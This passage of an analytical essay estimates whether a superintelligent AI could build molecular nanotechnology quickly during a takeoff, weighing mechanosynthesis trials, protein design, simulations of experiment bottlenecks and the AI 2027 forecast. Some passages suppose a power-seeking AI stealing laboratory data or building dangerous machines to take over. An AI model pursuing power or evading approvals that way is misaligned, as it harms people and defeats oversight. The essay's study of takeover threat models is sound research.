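| Remove one chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | Blue and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on prepared silicon | 184 of 197 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | Cowie and colleagues |
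| Lengthen one pair into a four-atom chain | 45 of 49 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Lengthen the other pair in the same way | 27 of 32 | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | Blue and colleagues |

The last four carbon operations in the table form a sequence that ends with two chains side by side. If each step succeeds as often as it did in these trials, the whole sequence succeeds about 70% of the time. That is impressive for eight atoms, but at a 93% success rate per step, a structure that needs 100 steps would come out right only about once in 1,400 attempts.

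Drexler's design for a robot arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take two million steps. To have an even chance of finishing without a mistake, a machine could fail only about once in three million steps. Even the perfect record in the last row can't show that a tool is anywhere near this reliable, because a tool that failed once in a hundred tries would have about a one-in-five chance of succeeding 163 times in a row.

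A machine could make more mistakes and still work if it could find and repair them. Blue and colleagues took a first step towards this when they used one operation to remove a stray silicon atom that another had left on the surface.

The process is also slow. Cowie and colleagues don't give a time per placement, but they scanned the surface again after each small step of the approach. If a placement takes ten minutes, which is a guess, building the robot arm would take 38 years. At Drexler's million steps a second, it would take two seconds. A thousand microscopes could cut the 38 years to two weeks if each built a separate part and somebody could join the parts. They would need a near-perfect vacuum and temperatures close to absolute zero, although the silicon-removing tool also worked at 77 kelvin, or about −196°C.

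*Mechanosynthesis*, an article on a website about cryonics, argues that Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" objections have turned out to be design problems. The website has an interest in the answer, because cryonicists hope that nanotechnology will one day repair frozen patients, but the article seems right on this point. The tools hold and release carbon in a vacuum, with no enzyme and no separate grip on each atom. Smalley's last argument still holds, because the list of reactions that work is longer than in 2003 but remains very short.

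Most of Drexler's second route also remains undemonstrated. Each tool molecule does one job, and nobody has shown how to reload it afterwards. Nobody has used this method to build a solid three-dimensional object, a moving part or a tool that makes other tools, or to run many tools at once. A machine that copies itself would need all of these. The evidence so far comes from one company, which has filed patents on the work and keeps the data private, so independent laboratories still need to repeat it.

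Moriarty has doubted that the method could ever produce large objects in whatever material one chooses, but in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he called Drexler's own choice of system careful and clever. Even if his doubts are correct, the technology could still be dangerous, because an AI that wanted power might only need to build a few well-chosen things from one well-chosen material.

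### Starting with proteins

AI has made proteins much easier to design. RFdiffusion, a program released in 2023, designed proteins to stick to chosen targets, and about one in five worked in the laboratory. BindCraft, a newer program, had success rates from 10% to 100%, depending on the target. A few years earlier, designers often had to test thousands of candidates to find one that worked.

These rates are encouraging for someone who needs one protein that sticks to one target, but a working machine needs many proteins that fit together. If each of ten parts has an even chance of working, a single set has about one chance in 1,000 of working. An AI could order 20 versions of every part at once and almost certainly get a working version of each, but it would have to test them to find out which ones worked. Getting a protein also takes longer than designing one. Ordering a gene and the protein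 made from it commonly takes several days to several weeks, so Yudkowsky's 72 hours is at the fast end.

Sticking to a target is also much simpler than building something. Chemists have come somewhat closer to building. titotal describes a molecular arm that picks up a cargo, swings it across and puts it down, driven by changes in the acidity of the surrounding liquid. Researchers can also fold DNA into cubes, spheres and flasks. But nobody has made a protein machine that follows a program to build parts out of something harder than protein.

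The difficult step would be going from proteins, which work in water and constantly jiggle, to the later machines in Drexler's plan, which are stiff and dry. titotal asked why a tool would place atoms better when held by a wobbly biological machine than when mounted on the end of a precise microscope. One possible answer is that proteins, unlike microscopes, can be made cheaply by the trillion. But this would help only if the reactions tolerated the wobbling, and it is not clear that enough of them would.

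### Can better design replace the laboratory?

Suppose that a superintelligence had read every paper in chemistry. How much would it still have to find out by trying?

The founder of a company trying to build Drexler's kind of nanotechnology has argued online that the laboratory work would take years, and that no amount of thinking could shorten it much. He said that Freitas and Merkle's simulations made very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory. The equations of quantum mechanics are too hard to solve exactly for more than a few atoms, so chemists use approximations, and the ones that need less computation model some of the weak forces between molecules poorly. An AI could invent a better approximation, but it would have to check it against reliable data, and the published results in this area are sparse and sometimes wrong.

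An AI safety researcher disagreed. He imagined 10,000 of the best human scientists and engineers with perfect memories and a billion years to think, but with limited computing power and effectively no useful experiments. He gave them about a 40% chance of designing working nanotechnology, and he expected a superintelligence to be more capable still. He thought a similar team with only the knowledge of 1900 could have invented aeroplanes and probably rockets. If they couldn't test a design, they could make it much stronger than necessary.

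The founder gave them no chance. He said they could think for a billion years and still not know how many fingers he was holding behind his back. He also objected to the comparison with aeroplanes. We know there was a path from 1900 to an aeroplane because people took it, but we don't know that there is one from today's laboratories to an assembler.

The comparison with fingers is too strong. A scientist can't work out from the laws of physics how many fingers a man is holding up, but those laws determine how carbon and silicon react, and a scientist can calculate some of it. The important question is how much can be calculated, and the Ottawa experiments offer some evidence on both sides.

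When the first tool pulls away from bare silicon, either the bond holding the carbon to the tool or the bond holding it to the surface must break. Blue and colleagues calculated the strengths of these bonds as 5.213 and 5.184 electronvolts, a difference of less than 1%. That was too close to predict which would break, so they had to do the experiment, and the tool left its carbon on the surface in 54% of trials.

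They then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which raised the strength of the first bond to 5.488 electronvolts. They expected the new tool to keep its carbon and pull silicon atoms out of the surface, and it did so every time. Their calculations were reliable once the design had a larger margin. This is the overbuilt design that the AI safety researcher had in mind. A superintelligence might find many reactions with wide margins and avoid the rest, which is roughly what Drexler told Smalley an engineer would do.

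Wide margins would not have prevented the trouble Moriarty's team had with the microscope and the surface, because nobody had thought to calculate it. Margins protect against errors in quantities the designer knows about. They help less with problems nobody has noticed, and a new technology tends to have many of them.

### How many experiments fit into a takeoff

The disagreement can be put as a sum:

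lead time = number of cycles × length of a cycle + construction time

A cycle here means designing something, making it, testing it and learning enough to design the next thing. Only serial cycles count, so an AI that tests 1,000 designs at once has completed one cycle, although it may have learned enough to skip several later ones.

If each cycle takes three days, a 12-hour takeoff is too short for even one, a two-week takeoff allows four, and a ten-month takeoff allows about 100. If each cycle takes 30 days, two weeks is too short for one, and ten months allows ten.

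Neither side has said how many cycles it would take, so these figures are guesses. Yudkowsky's scenario suggests about four generations of machines, each working the first time. The company founder spoke only of years, which would mean 60 cycles if we assume five years of monthly experiments. At the same rate, titotal's 60 years would be about 730 cycles, but this is probably too many, because researchers in a neglected field run few experiments a year.

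| Guess | Cycles | Time if a cycle takes 3 days | Time if a cycle takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every generation works first time | 4 | 12 days | 4 months |
| A five-year programme of monthly experiments | 60 | 6 months | 5 years |
| Sixty years of monthly experiments | 730 | 6 years | 60 years |

These times leave out construction. The range from 12 days to 60 years reflects how little anyone knows, but some conclusions hold whichever guess is right. Nanotechnology could arrive within a two-week takeoff only if the AI needed just a handful of cycles and completed each one in days. A takeoff of nine or ten months is long enough for the middle guess only if each cycle takes three days. With monthly cycles, even the founder's programme would finish years after the takeoff.

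The human record is closer to the lower rows. According to Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of the Ottawa scientists joined the company's predecessor in 2008, and the company reported its first placements of carbon in 2026. Those 18 years had room for about 220 monthly cycles, and they ended with a chain of four carbon atoms. But much of that time must have gone into calculations, funding and building equipment, which a superintelligence could speed up or do in parallel. Far fewer than 220 experiments may have had to wait for the results of earlier ones.

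A future AI would not have to repeat those 18 years either. It could read the papers, hire the laboratory or steal its unpublished data, and begin where the company left off. Each year of human work on mechanosynthesis before a takeoff leaves less to do after it. Weaker AI systems could do more of the work during the takeoff, which could give a superintelligence a well-tested set of reactions on its first day.

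The length of each cycle matters as much as the number of cycles. An AI that needs 60 cycles would finish almost four and a half years sooner if each took three days instead of 30, even if it were no better at chemistry. It could save some of that time by paying for faster deliveries, running a laboratory day and night, or preparing the next ten experiments while it waits for the result of the last. But chemicals take time to react and a microscope takes time to cool to four degrees above absolute zero, so even a superintelligence would have to wait for them unless it found an experiment that did not need them.

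## A simulation of how far intelligence can shorten physical experiments

A superintelligence that has to wait for experiments could still choose them better than people do and waste less time on ones that fail. Luuk (2026), of the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, tries to calculate how much time this would save in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. He concludes that a superintelligence would still need months or years to invent a new physical technology.

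### Six conditions for a catastrophe within weeks

Luuk breaks the story of a sudden AI catastrophe into a chain of conditions. He uses "fast" to mean anything from minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slow" to mean months to years.

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either knows enough to cause a catastrophe already, or it doesn't.
3. If it doesn't, it learns the rest fast.
4. It uses this knowledge to gain control of something dangerous enough, also fast.
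5. The knowledge and the control together make it able to cause a catastrophe.
6. It does so without much delay.

He uses his argument about experiments against the third condition. If an AI needs knowledge that nobody has and that only the physical world can provide, he expects the learning to be slow and the chain to fail at that step. He accepts two exceptions. The AI might already know enough, or everything it needs to learn might be digital, such as software flaws, which it could test at computer speed. Yudkowsky could claim the first exception for his mail-order proteins, since the AI in his scenario works out how to design them from existing data.

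Luuk describes his target as "fast takeoff", but his clock starts when a superintelligence already exists, so his limit applies to the build-out time.

### How much better choices can save

Imagine an agent with a large pool of hypotheses, of which only a fraction r would turn out to be useful. With probability q, the agent picks the best one. Otherwise it guesses, and its guess succeeds with probability r. Its success rate per test is therefore:

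success rate = q + (1 − q)r

Luuk uses q as his measure of intelligence. He gives an ordinary agent a q of 0.1 and a superintelligent one a q of 0.9. If one hypothesis in ten is useful, the ordinary agent succeeds in 19% of its tests and needs about 5.3 tests for each success. The superintelligent agent succeeds in 91% and needs about 1.1. Both wait equally long for each result, so the speed-up is the ratio of the two success rates:

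| Share of useful hypotheses (r) | Ordinary agent's success rate | Superintelligent agent's success rate | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 95% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 91% | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 90.1% | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 10.1% | 90.0% | 8.9 |

The speed-up is at most ninefold. When useful hypotheses are very rare, guesses almost never succeed, so nearly all progress comes from deliberate choices. The superintelligent agent makes nine times as many of these as the ordinary agent.

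The cap of nine is 0.9 divided by a q of 0.1, and Luuk chose both numbers. Nobody has measured q for a human scientist. He also tried weaker agents, with q values of 0.009 and 0.0009, which raise the cap to 100 and 1,000.

Better choices can raise a success rate to at most 100%, so the largest possible speed-up from them is one divided by the present success rate. Protein designers who needed thousands of tests for each success could have become thousands of times more efficient, but at RFdiffusion's success rate of about one in five, perfect choices would save at most another factor of five. Better choices in protein design cut the number of tests per success by far more than a factor of nine. The calendar time probably fell by much less, because a laboratory can test many candidates at once.

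### Nine tests in a row

The formula treats r as fixed, but in a real search the pool of hypotheses changes as the agent uses up good ones or rules out bad ones. Luuk therefore simulated the search on NK landscapes, which the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced. In this version, an NK landscape is like a machine with 100 switches. How much each switch adds to the machine's performance depends on the positions of a few others. An agent can improve the machine almost one switch at a time when each switch depends on two others, but when each depends on six, a change that would have helped earlier may do harm later.

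Each hypothesis in the simulation is a claim that flipping a particular switch will help. The agent tests one hypothesis at a time, keeps the changes that work and loses the time it spent on those that don't. It can test some hypotheses only after it has confirmed others, as a chemist must make a molecule before studying its reactions. Luuk also added hypotheses that never help.

He ran six scenarios. In two of them, the agent starts with 70% of the facts and has to connect what it knows. In the other four, it starts with 10%, and useless hypotheses outnumber the rest nine to one. Two of these four are digital and two are physical. One digital scenario and one physical scenario also include ten points where the agent must wait for approval. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. He ran each scenario 100 times at each of five levels of intelligence, for a total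 of 3,000 runs. The table gives the average time until an agent had made all the improvements it could.

| Scenario | Ordinary agent (q = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (q = 0.9) | Perfect chooser (q = 1) | Speed-up, ordinary to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most facts known, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most facts known, three useless hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
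| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

The first two rows show that a large speed-up doesn't necessarily mean fast progress. Adding useless hypotheses raised the speed-up from 1.8 to 7.5, but only because the ordinary agent took more than four times as long. The superintelligent agent also took slightly longer. Developing nanotechnology within days would require the total time to be short, and a large advantage over human scientists doesn't guarantee that.

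Approvals slowed the superintelligent agent the most. They made it almost five times slower in the digital scenario, but made the ordinary agent only 1.6 times slower, because that agent was already wasting most of its time. Luuk concludes that governments should worry more about what an AI can control and find out than about how intelligent it is.

The perfect chooser needs 902 units in the physical scenario and 9.4 in the digital one. Both amount to about nine tests in a row, and nearly the whole difference comes from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. Luuk never converts a unit into hours or days, so we can't determine from the simulation whether 902 units is a long time. The perfect chooser would finish in nine hours if each physical test took an hour, in 27 days if each took three days, and in nine months if each took 30 days. To finish within two weeks, it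 would have to complete each test in about a day and a half.

His case against a catastrophe within weeks therefore rests on how long real experiments take, and he gives examples from his own industry. Making a new drug molecule takes days to weeks, testing whether it is poisonous takes weeks to months, and trials in patients take years. These experiments are slow, but an AI trying to build a molecular machine would not have to prove that the machine was safe for patients.

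Nine is also a poor estimate of how many experiments a real technology needs. In the physical scenario, 90 of the 100 facts are unknown at the start, but the agents confirm only about nine to twelve of them. The rest either don't help or depend on something the agents could not confirm. A different landscape would give a different number. For nanotechnology, the guesses in the previous section ranged from 4 to 730 cycles.

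### What the simulated agent cannot do

The agent works at a single bench. In the physical scenario it starts with about 990 hypotheses, so a laboratory with 1,000 benches could test every available one at once, and even an agent that guessed at random would find the useful ones. Laboratory space would then matter more than intelligence. Luuk answers that parallel tests produce more results but no single result sooner, and that later experiments often depend on earlier ones. Both points are true, but the work could still take fewer than nine serial cycles.

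Running many tests at once already saves a lot of time in some fields. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated chemistry laboratory that handled 16 samples at a time and ran 688 experiments in eight days. Doing them by hand would have taken almost a year, at an estimated half a day each.

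The simulated agent also can't design a more informative test. Each of its tests gives a yes or no about one hypothesis, so intelligence only helps it choose which hypothesis to check. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 chemicals has some effect. A chemist who tests them one by one will need about 500 tests on average. If the chemicals don't interfere with each other, she could mix 500 of them, see whether the mixture works, and keep halving the remaining candidates this way until she finds the right one in at most ten tests.

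Luuk replies that better experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor, and that his perfect chooser is already close to the minimum. But the chooser is close to the minimum only for the kind of test he allows. A constant factor can also matter a lot, since a tenfold reduction would shorten nine months to about four weeks.

The agent also cannot replace a test with a calculation or invent a quicker one. Luuk calls the fixed length of a test the strongest assumption in his model. He argues that a new method would need testing at the old speed, but concedes that later experiments could then go much faster, which his simulation leaves out. He is more sceptical that reasoning alone could replace tests, noting that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012.

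The search for the Higgs boson is a poor guide to how an AI would build a tool, because physicists needed an enormous machine to detect the particle. An engineer who calculates that a tool should work can often test it by building it, as the Ottawa researchers did with their silicon-removing tool.

All these omissions make the simulated agent slower than a real superintelligence might be, but others make it faster. Every simulated test gives a clear and correct result, while Moriarty's team spent ten months on a diamond surface that they could hardly see. A real AI would also have to build and repair its equipment and find out why experiments failed. The simulation is therefore useful mainly for separating the time that intelligence can save by avoiding wasted tests from the time needed to run the remaining tests, which better choices can't shorten.

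### A century of technology in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse expect much faster progress. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, starting soon after AI systems can together do as much research as all human scientists. At ten times the historical pace, the first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission.

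They start from an equation that economists use for the growth of technology:

growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^0.75 ÷ (level of technology)^2.4

The 0.75 reflects that researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work. The 2.4 reflects how much harder new ideas become to find once people have found the easy ones. To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by about 29 over ten years. Together, these increases multiply research effort by about 620.

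MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year, which multiplies it about ten million times in a decade and produces as much progress as more than 300 years at the old rate.

A cognitive scientist objected in a reply that they count better computers when measuring the growth of AI research, but not of human research. The objection is fair, but the gap between the two growth rates is so large that fixing this inconsistency would probably not change the conclusion. Whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments matters more.

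MacAskill and Moorhouse give three reasons to think that AI can at least partly overcome the limits that slow physical experiments place on progress. First, economy-wide progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics made no progress. Second, AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning each experiment and analysing its results, while people, and later robots, ran many more experiments. Third, developers could train AI specifically for research and make it expert in many fields at once, whereas evolution never selected human brains for doing science.

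The point about averages is little help to someone asking about one technology, because a century of average progress could include hardly any progress in nanotechnology. The other two reasons apply to nanotechnology, but we can't tell from them how much time would be saved.

To allow for experiments and equipment, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the research effort they require by another factor of ten. They support this with an equation in which thinking accounts for 70% of the input to research, and equipment and physical labour for the other 30%. In that equation, more thinking can always make up for a lack of equipment, although each further shortfall takes more thinking to offset than the last. The equation sets no minimum time for an experiment, so it doesn't account for Luuk's objection.

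In one footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try an equation closer to his view. As AI researchers multiply, they finish the work they can divide up, then wait for experiments that must be run one after another. Progress then rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort makes technology grow about 13 times as fast, without counting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their case is no longer clear under this equation. Their forecast is therefore much less secure for fields in which scientists mostly wait for results.

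Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that extra researchers help only as far as someone can divide up the work and combine the results. A shortage of researchers has usually been a greater problem than coordinating them, but this could change if AI made researchers extremely plentiful.

### Fast fields and slow fields

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, estimates that thinking and routine mathematical work may account for 90% of what holds back pure mathematics. If AI made that work instantaneous, the remaining 10% would take as long as before, and mathematics would advance ten times as fast. A field in which thinking takes up half the time could advance only twice as fast. Duraisamy cautions that the proportions might change as AI improves. A chemist with much better simulations, for example, might need far fewer experiments.

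Hebenstreit and colleagues make a similar calculation for biology, but they also let AI speed up the physical work. Their example is a three-year project with 24 months of thinking and 12 months of experiments. Three of those 12 months are time that nobody can shorten, because cells have to grow or a disease has to develop. They assume that future AI could do the thinking 100 times as fast and the rest of the laboratory work 25 times as fast:

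24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months

The project goes ten times as fast, and waiting now takes up more than 80% of its duration. An infinitely fast AI would save only about 18 more days. In a project with no such wait, the original AI would finish in less than three weeks. The speedup therefore depends mostly on how much of the waiting is unavoidable, which varies from one experiment to another.

The factors of 100 and 25 come from the more impressive results that Hebenstreit and colleagues found in published studies, often for a single task under good conditions. Of the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted, seven thought 25 was too high for running experiments, and all seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought 100 was too high. The sample is small, and scientists may find it hard to imagine laboratories very different from their own, but they know about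 delays that a study of one automated task could miss. One mentioned, for example, that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time.

A protein-engineering project described by Hebenstreit and colleagues is closer to Yudkowsky's scenario. AI helped run the project, which took six months, including shipping delays. Such work normally takes six to twelve months. The researchers who ran it thought that better planning could have cut the time to two months, and that a laboratory working without interruption might have needed only one or two weeks. Little of this difference depended on how well the AI understood proteins.

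At ten times the ordinary pace, titotal's guess of at least 60 years for nanotechnology would become at least six years. A nine-month takeoff would contain about seven and a half years of ordinary progress, and a two-week takeoff about five months. Nanotechnology could advance faster than the average if most of the remaining work is design and calculation, but it would advance more slowly if each new tool has to wait for the one before it, as in Drexler's plan.

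## AI 2027: how the forecast reaches superintelligence in months

The nine-month takeoff used in these comparisons comes from AI 2027, which five people wrote. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on it full time. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander spent much less time on it but rewrote several drafts. Lifland told AXRP that the rewrites probably contributed a lot to the project's success.

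Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) used the calculation in *Takeoff Forecast* to help decide how far apart to put the milestones in *AI 2027*, but they did not derive the story from it. Lifland said that making the takeoff twice as fast or twice as slow would have meant rewriting a great deal, so the forecast mostly explains what the authors already thought. It needs to be judged on its own inputs, separately from the story.

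### Four milestones

The forecast begins with a superhuman coder. An AI qualifies if a company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the AI for every human researcher it employs, and each copy finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is also twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that researcher is above the median. If the best researcher is three times as productive as the median, this AI is about nine times as productive as the best researcher, not counting its speed or number of copies. Superintelligence extends roughly the same standard to every cognitive task.

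Kokotajlo and Lifland give each milestone an AI R&D multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research goes with the AI's help. With a multiplier of 5, a company makes as much progress in one week as it would in five weeks without any AI newer than 2024. The multiplier covers only software progress, meaning better algorithms and data. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume the company gets no more chips during the takeoff, so they are forecasting a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster on the same hardware.

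| Milestone | AI R&D multiplier | Date in the story | Median forecast (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | August 2027 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | November 2027 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | December 2027 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

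### Turning years of work into months

For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate the human-only time, which is how long the company's researchers would need to cross the gap without AI help. They then divide:

calendar time = human-only time ÷ AI R&D multiplier

Suppose that people would need three years. With a constant multiplier of 5, the work takes three fifths of a year, or 7.2 months. But the AI gets better along the way, so the multiplier should rise. Kokotajlo and Lifland raise it exponentially, by the same percentage for each equal share of the work. If it starts at a and ends at b, the formula becomes:

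calendar time = human-only time × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a)

If the multiplier rises from 5 to 25, three years of work take 3.6 months. The same formula reproduces the medians that Kokotajlo and Lifland report from their simulation. For example, it gives 0.16 years for 95 years of work with a multiplier rising from 250 to 2,000, which matches their figure exactly.

To finish three years of work in 12 hours, a company would need an average multiplier of about 2,200. That is slightly more than Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to a superintelligence, and the company would need it from the start, when its AI could do little more than write code.

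| Gap | Human-only time (80% interval) | Median calendar time | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of no gap | 4 months | none to 11 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 4 months | 2 weeks to 56 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 2 months | 4 days to over 100 years |

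Unaided humans would need more than a century to do all this. Before rounding, the three medians add up to about nine months, as in the story, but the median for the whole takeoff is about 13 months. It is longer because each gap can turn out far longer than expected but not far shorter, and a long delay in any one of them makes the whole takeoff late.

The fast end of the forecast is also measured in months. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought one of the later gaps might take days, but gave the whole takeoff only about a 10% chance of finishing within three months. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a slower start, with combined medians of about six and a half months for the first gap and a year for the second.

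### Where the human-only years come from

For the first gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered what a superhuman coder might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would already be a superhuman researcher, and a 25% chance that it would need new training tasks but no extra computing power, which people could manage in about two years. They gave a 30% chance that the training would need much more computing power, and another 30% chance that researchers would first have to solve a scientific problem, such as how an AI can learn from less data. Either of these would take people about five years. They estimated years rather than decades because AI researchers had overcome similar obstacles in the previous ten years.

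The 19 years for the second gap come from a small calculation. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that AI software would represent about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, when an AI first matched the company's median researcher. People would need five more years to build one that matched the best. The total would then have grown from 10 years to 15, or by a factor of 1.5. A superintelligent researcher is twice as far beyond the best human, so they applied that factor twice:

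15 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 33.75 years, or about 19 more than 15

If the first step took ten years instead of five, the total would double from 10 years to 20, and two more doublings would bring it to 80. The second gap would then need 60 human-only years. At the same multipliers, closing that gap would take about 11 months instead of less than four, so doubling that one guess makes this part of the takeoff about three times as long.

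The last gap is between being superintelligent at AI research and being superintelligent at everything. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that crossing it would require about half as much improvement as the second gap did, because many research skills should transfer. This is one of the most important guesses for nanotechnology because it covers chemistry and engineering. An AI could be extremely good at making AI more efficient and still lack the experience to run a chemistry laboratory.

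Lifland called the human-only years the biggest weakness of the method, because it is hard even to know how to ask people about them. Nobody has watched, or will watch, a company try to build a superintelligence without AI help. The published ranges are also too narrow in that Kokotajlo and Lifland treated the multipliers as known. Halving every multiplier would double the time each gap takes.

### Computing power as a limit

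AI research needs experiments, though not chemical laboratories. Researchers test an idea by training small models, then larger ones, and these experiments compete for the same chips. If a company had a million AIs doing research, most of them might therefore be waiting for chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to account for this. They assumed that a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast, but expected research as a whole to go only five times as fast, since people would still have to wait for experiments and think about the results. They expected most of the gain to come from using chips better. AI coders could find bugs before an experiment begins, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and prepare the next one so quickly that the chips for the most important project are never idle.

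Their estimate for a superhuman AI researcher deals with the shortage more directly. If researchers work 30 times as fast on the same chips, each has one thirtieth as much computing power per unit of work. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers gave a median answer that they would progress at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of the computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, who run bigger experiments, and estimated 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power:

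30 × 0.22 ≈ 7

Researchers who work 30 times as fast would therefore make progress only seven times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiplied by 3 for having many more researchers, by 2.5 for making them all as good as the best, and by roughly a half because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. This gave 26, close to the 25 they used.

The result depends heavily on the six answers and on how much they are adjusted. If having a tenth of the computing power cut progress to 20% of its usual speed instead of 40%, the same steps would give a multiplier of about 10. If the later multipliers shrank in proportion, crossing the second gap would take about nine months instead of less than four.

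Kokotajlo and Lifland checked their multiplier of 25 for the superhuman researcher in two other ways. In the first, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers averaged about a fivefold speed-up in overall progress, which Kokotajlo and Lifland adjusted to 24 for software alone. In the second, the two forecasters listed the ways a superhuman researcher could save time and multiplied the savings together, but they rejected the result, 417, as too high. They acknowledge that their multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder may also be too high, because it came from the same kind of list.

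Some critics argue more simply that the tasks AI can't speed up limit how fast research can go. This argument, known as Amdahl's law, also lies behind Duraisamy's estimates for mathematics. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the company doesn't have to keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. Even if half of researchers' time goes into running experiments that AI can't shorten, AI could still more than double the speed of research by choosing experiments that teach the researchers more.

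Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company of its best researchers with a company of its median ones. The median answer was that the best researchers would make progress 6.25 times as fast, with about a threefold difference coming from their choice of experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland saw no sign that people were near the limit of this skill, and they guessed that the best possible AI would be at least 1,000 times better than the best human at choosing experiments.

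In Luuk's simulation, the agent can only avoid failures, so this would be possible only if people's experiments failed more than 999 times in 1,000. That limit is too strict for AI research, where successful experiments differ enormously in value and one new design may be worth more than 1,000 small adjustments. But eight people's opinions of their colleagues are poor evidence about ability a thousand times greater than that of the best colleague.

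### titotal's critique

titotal, who wrote the history of the diamond project, also wrote a long critique of AI 2027's modelling. It was mainly about the forecast for the superhuman coder, before the takeoff begins. In one version of that forecast, the length of task an AI can do keeps doubling, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. A curve like this reaches infinity after ten times the length of the first doubling, whether the AI starts with tasks of one second or one hour. titotal objected that the forecast owed more to the choice of curve than to the data.

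Lifland accepted several of titotal's points and changed the model, though he thought titotal too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. The AI Futures Project also found other mistakes itself. The old model overestimated how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived, partly because of a bug, and it ignored that software improvements get harder to find. Correcting the overestimate moved the coder's predicted arrival about two years later.

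The second mistake affects the takeoff calculation less. Human-only time already includes the growing difficulty of research, because people in the imagined company would face the same hard problems as the AI. But titotal's point about curves still applies. In AI 2027's takeoff, each doubling of the AI R&D multiplier takes about 70% as long as the previous one, so an endless series of doublings would take 3.3 times as long as the first. If each took 90% as long, the series would take ten times as long. Nobody can yet measure this percentage, so the takeoff could be three times as long.

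### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both calculations with one larger model. It divides AI research into coding and research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. The company automates coding first, then research taste, after which the AI improves itself without human researchers. In this model, unlike the earlier forecast, the company can also buy more chips.

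Research taste matters most in the fastest takeoffs. Lifland recalled that in the model, even unlimited free coding would speed up research only about 15 times, because the company would run short of chips for its experiments. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so a company whose taste doubles gets twice as much out of the same chips.

Two numbers, M and β, determine whether this process can reinforce itself. Software efficiency is how much capability a company gets from each unit of computing power. When it rises tenfold, the AI has better research taste, and research effort rises by a factor of 10^M. But ideas also get harder to find, so for another tenfold gain the company must multiply its total research to date by 10^β.

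With Lifland's median settings, M is about 0.25 and β about 0.32. Each tenfold gain in efficiency then multiplies research effort by 1.8, but the next tenfold gain needs 2.1 times as much research as the last, so it takes about 17% longer. Progress slows unless the company adds chips or gets more help from coding.

If M were 0.65, effort would rise 4.5-fold while the work still rose 2.1-fold, so each tenfold gain would take less than half as long as the one before. This is faster than exponential growth, in which every tenfold gain takes the same time. Growth is faster than exponential whenever M is greater than β, the value at which effort and work grow equally fast.

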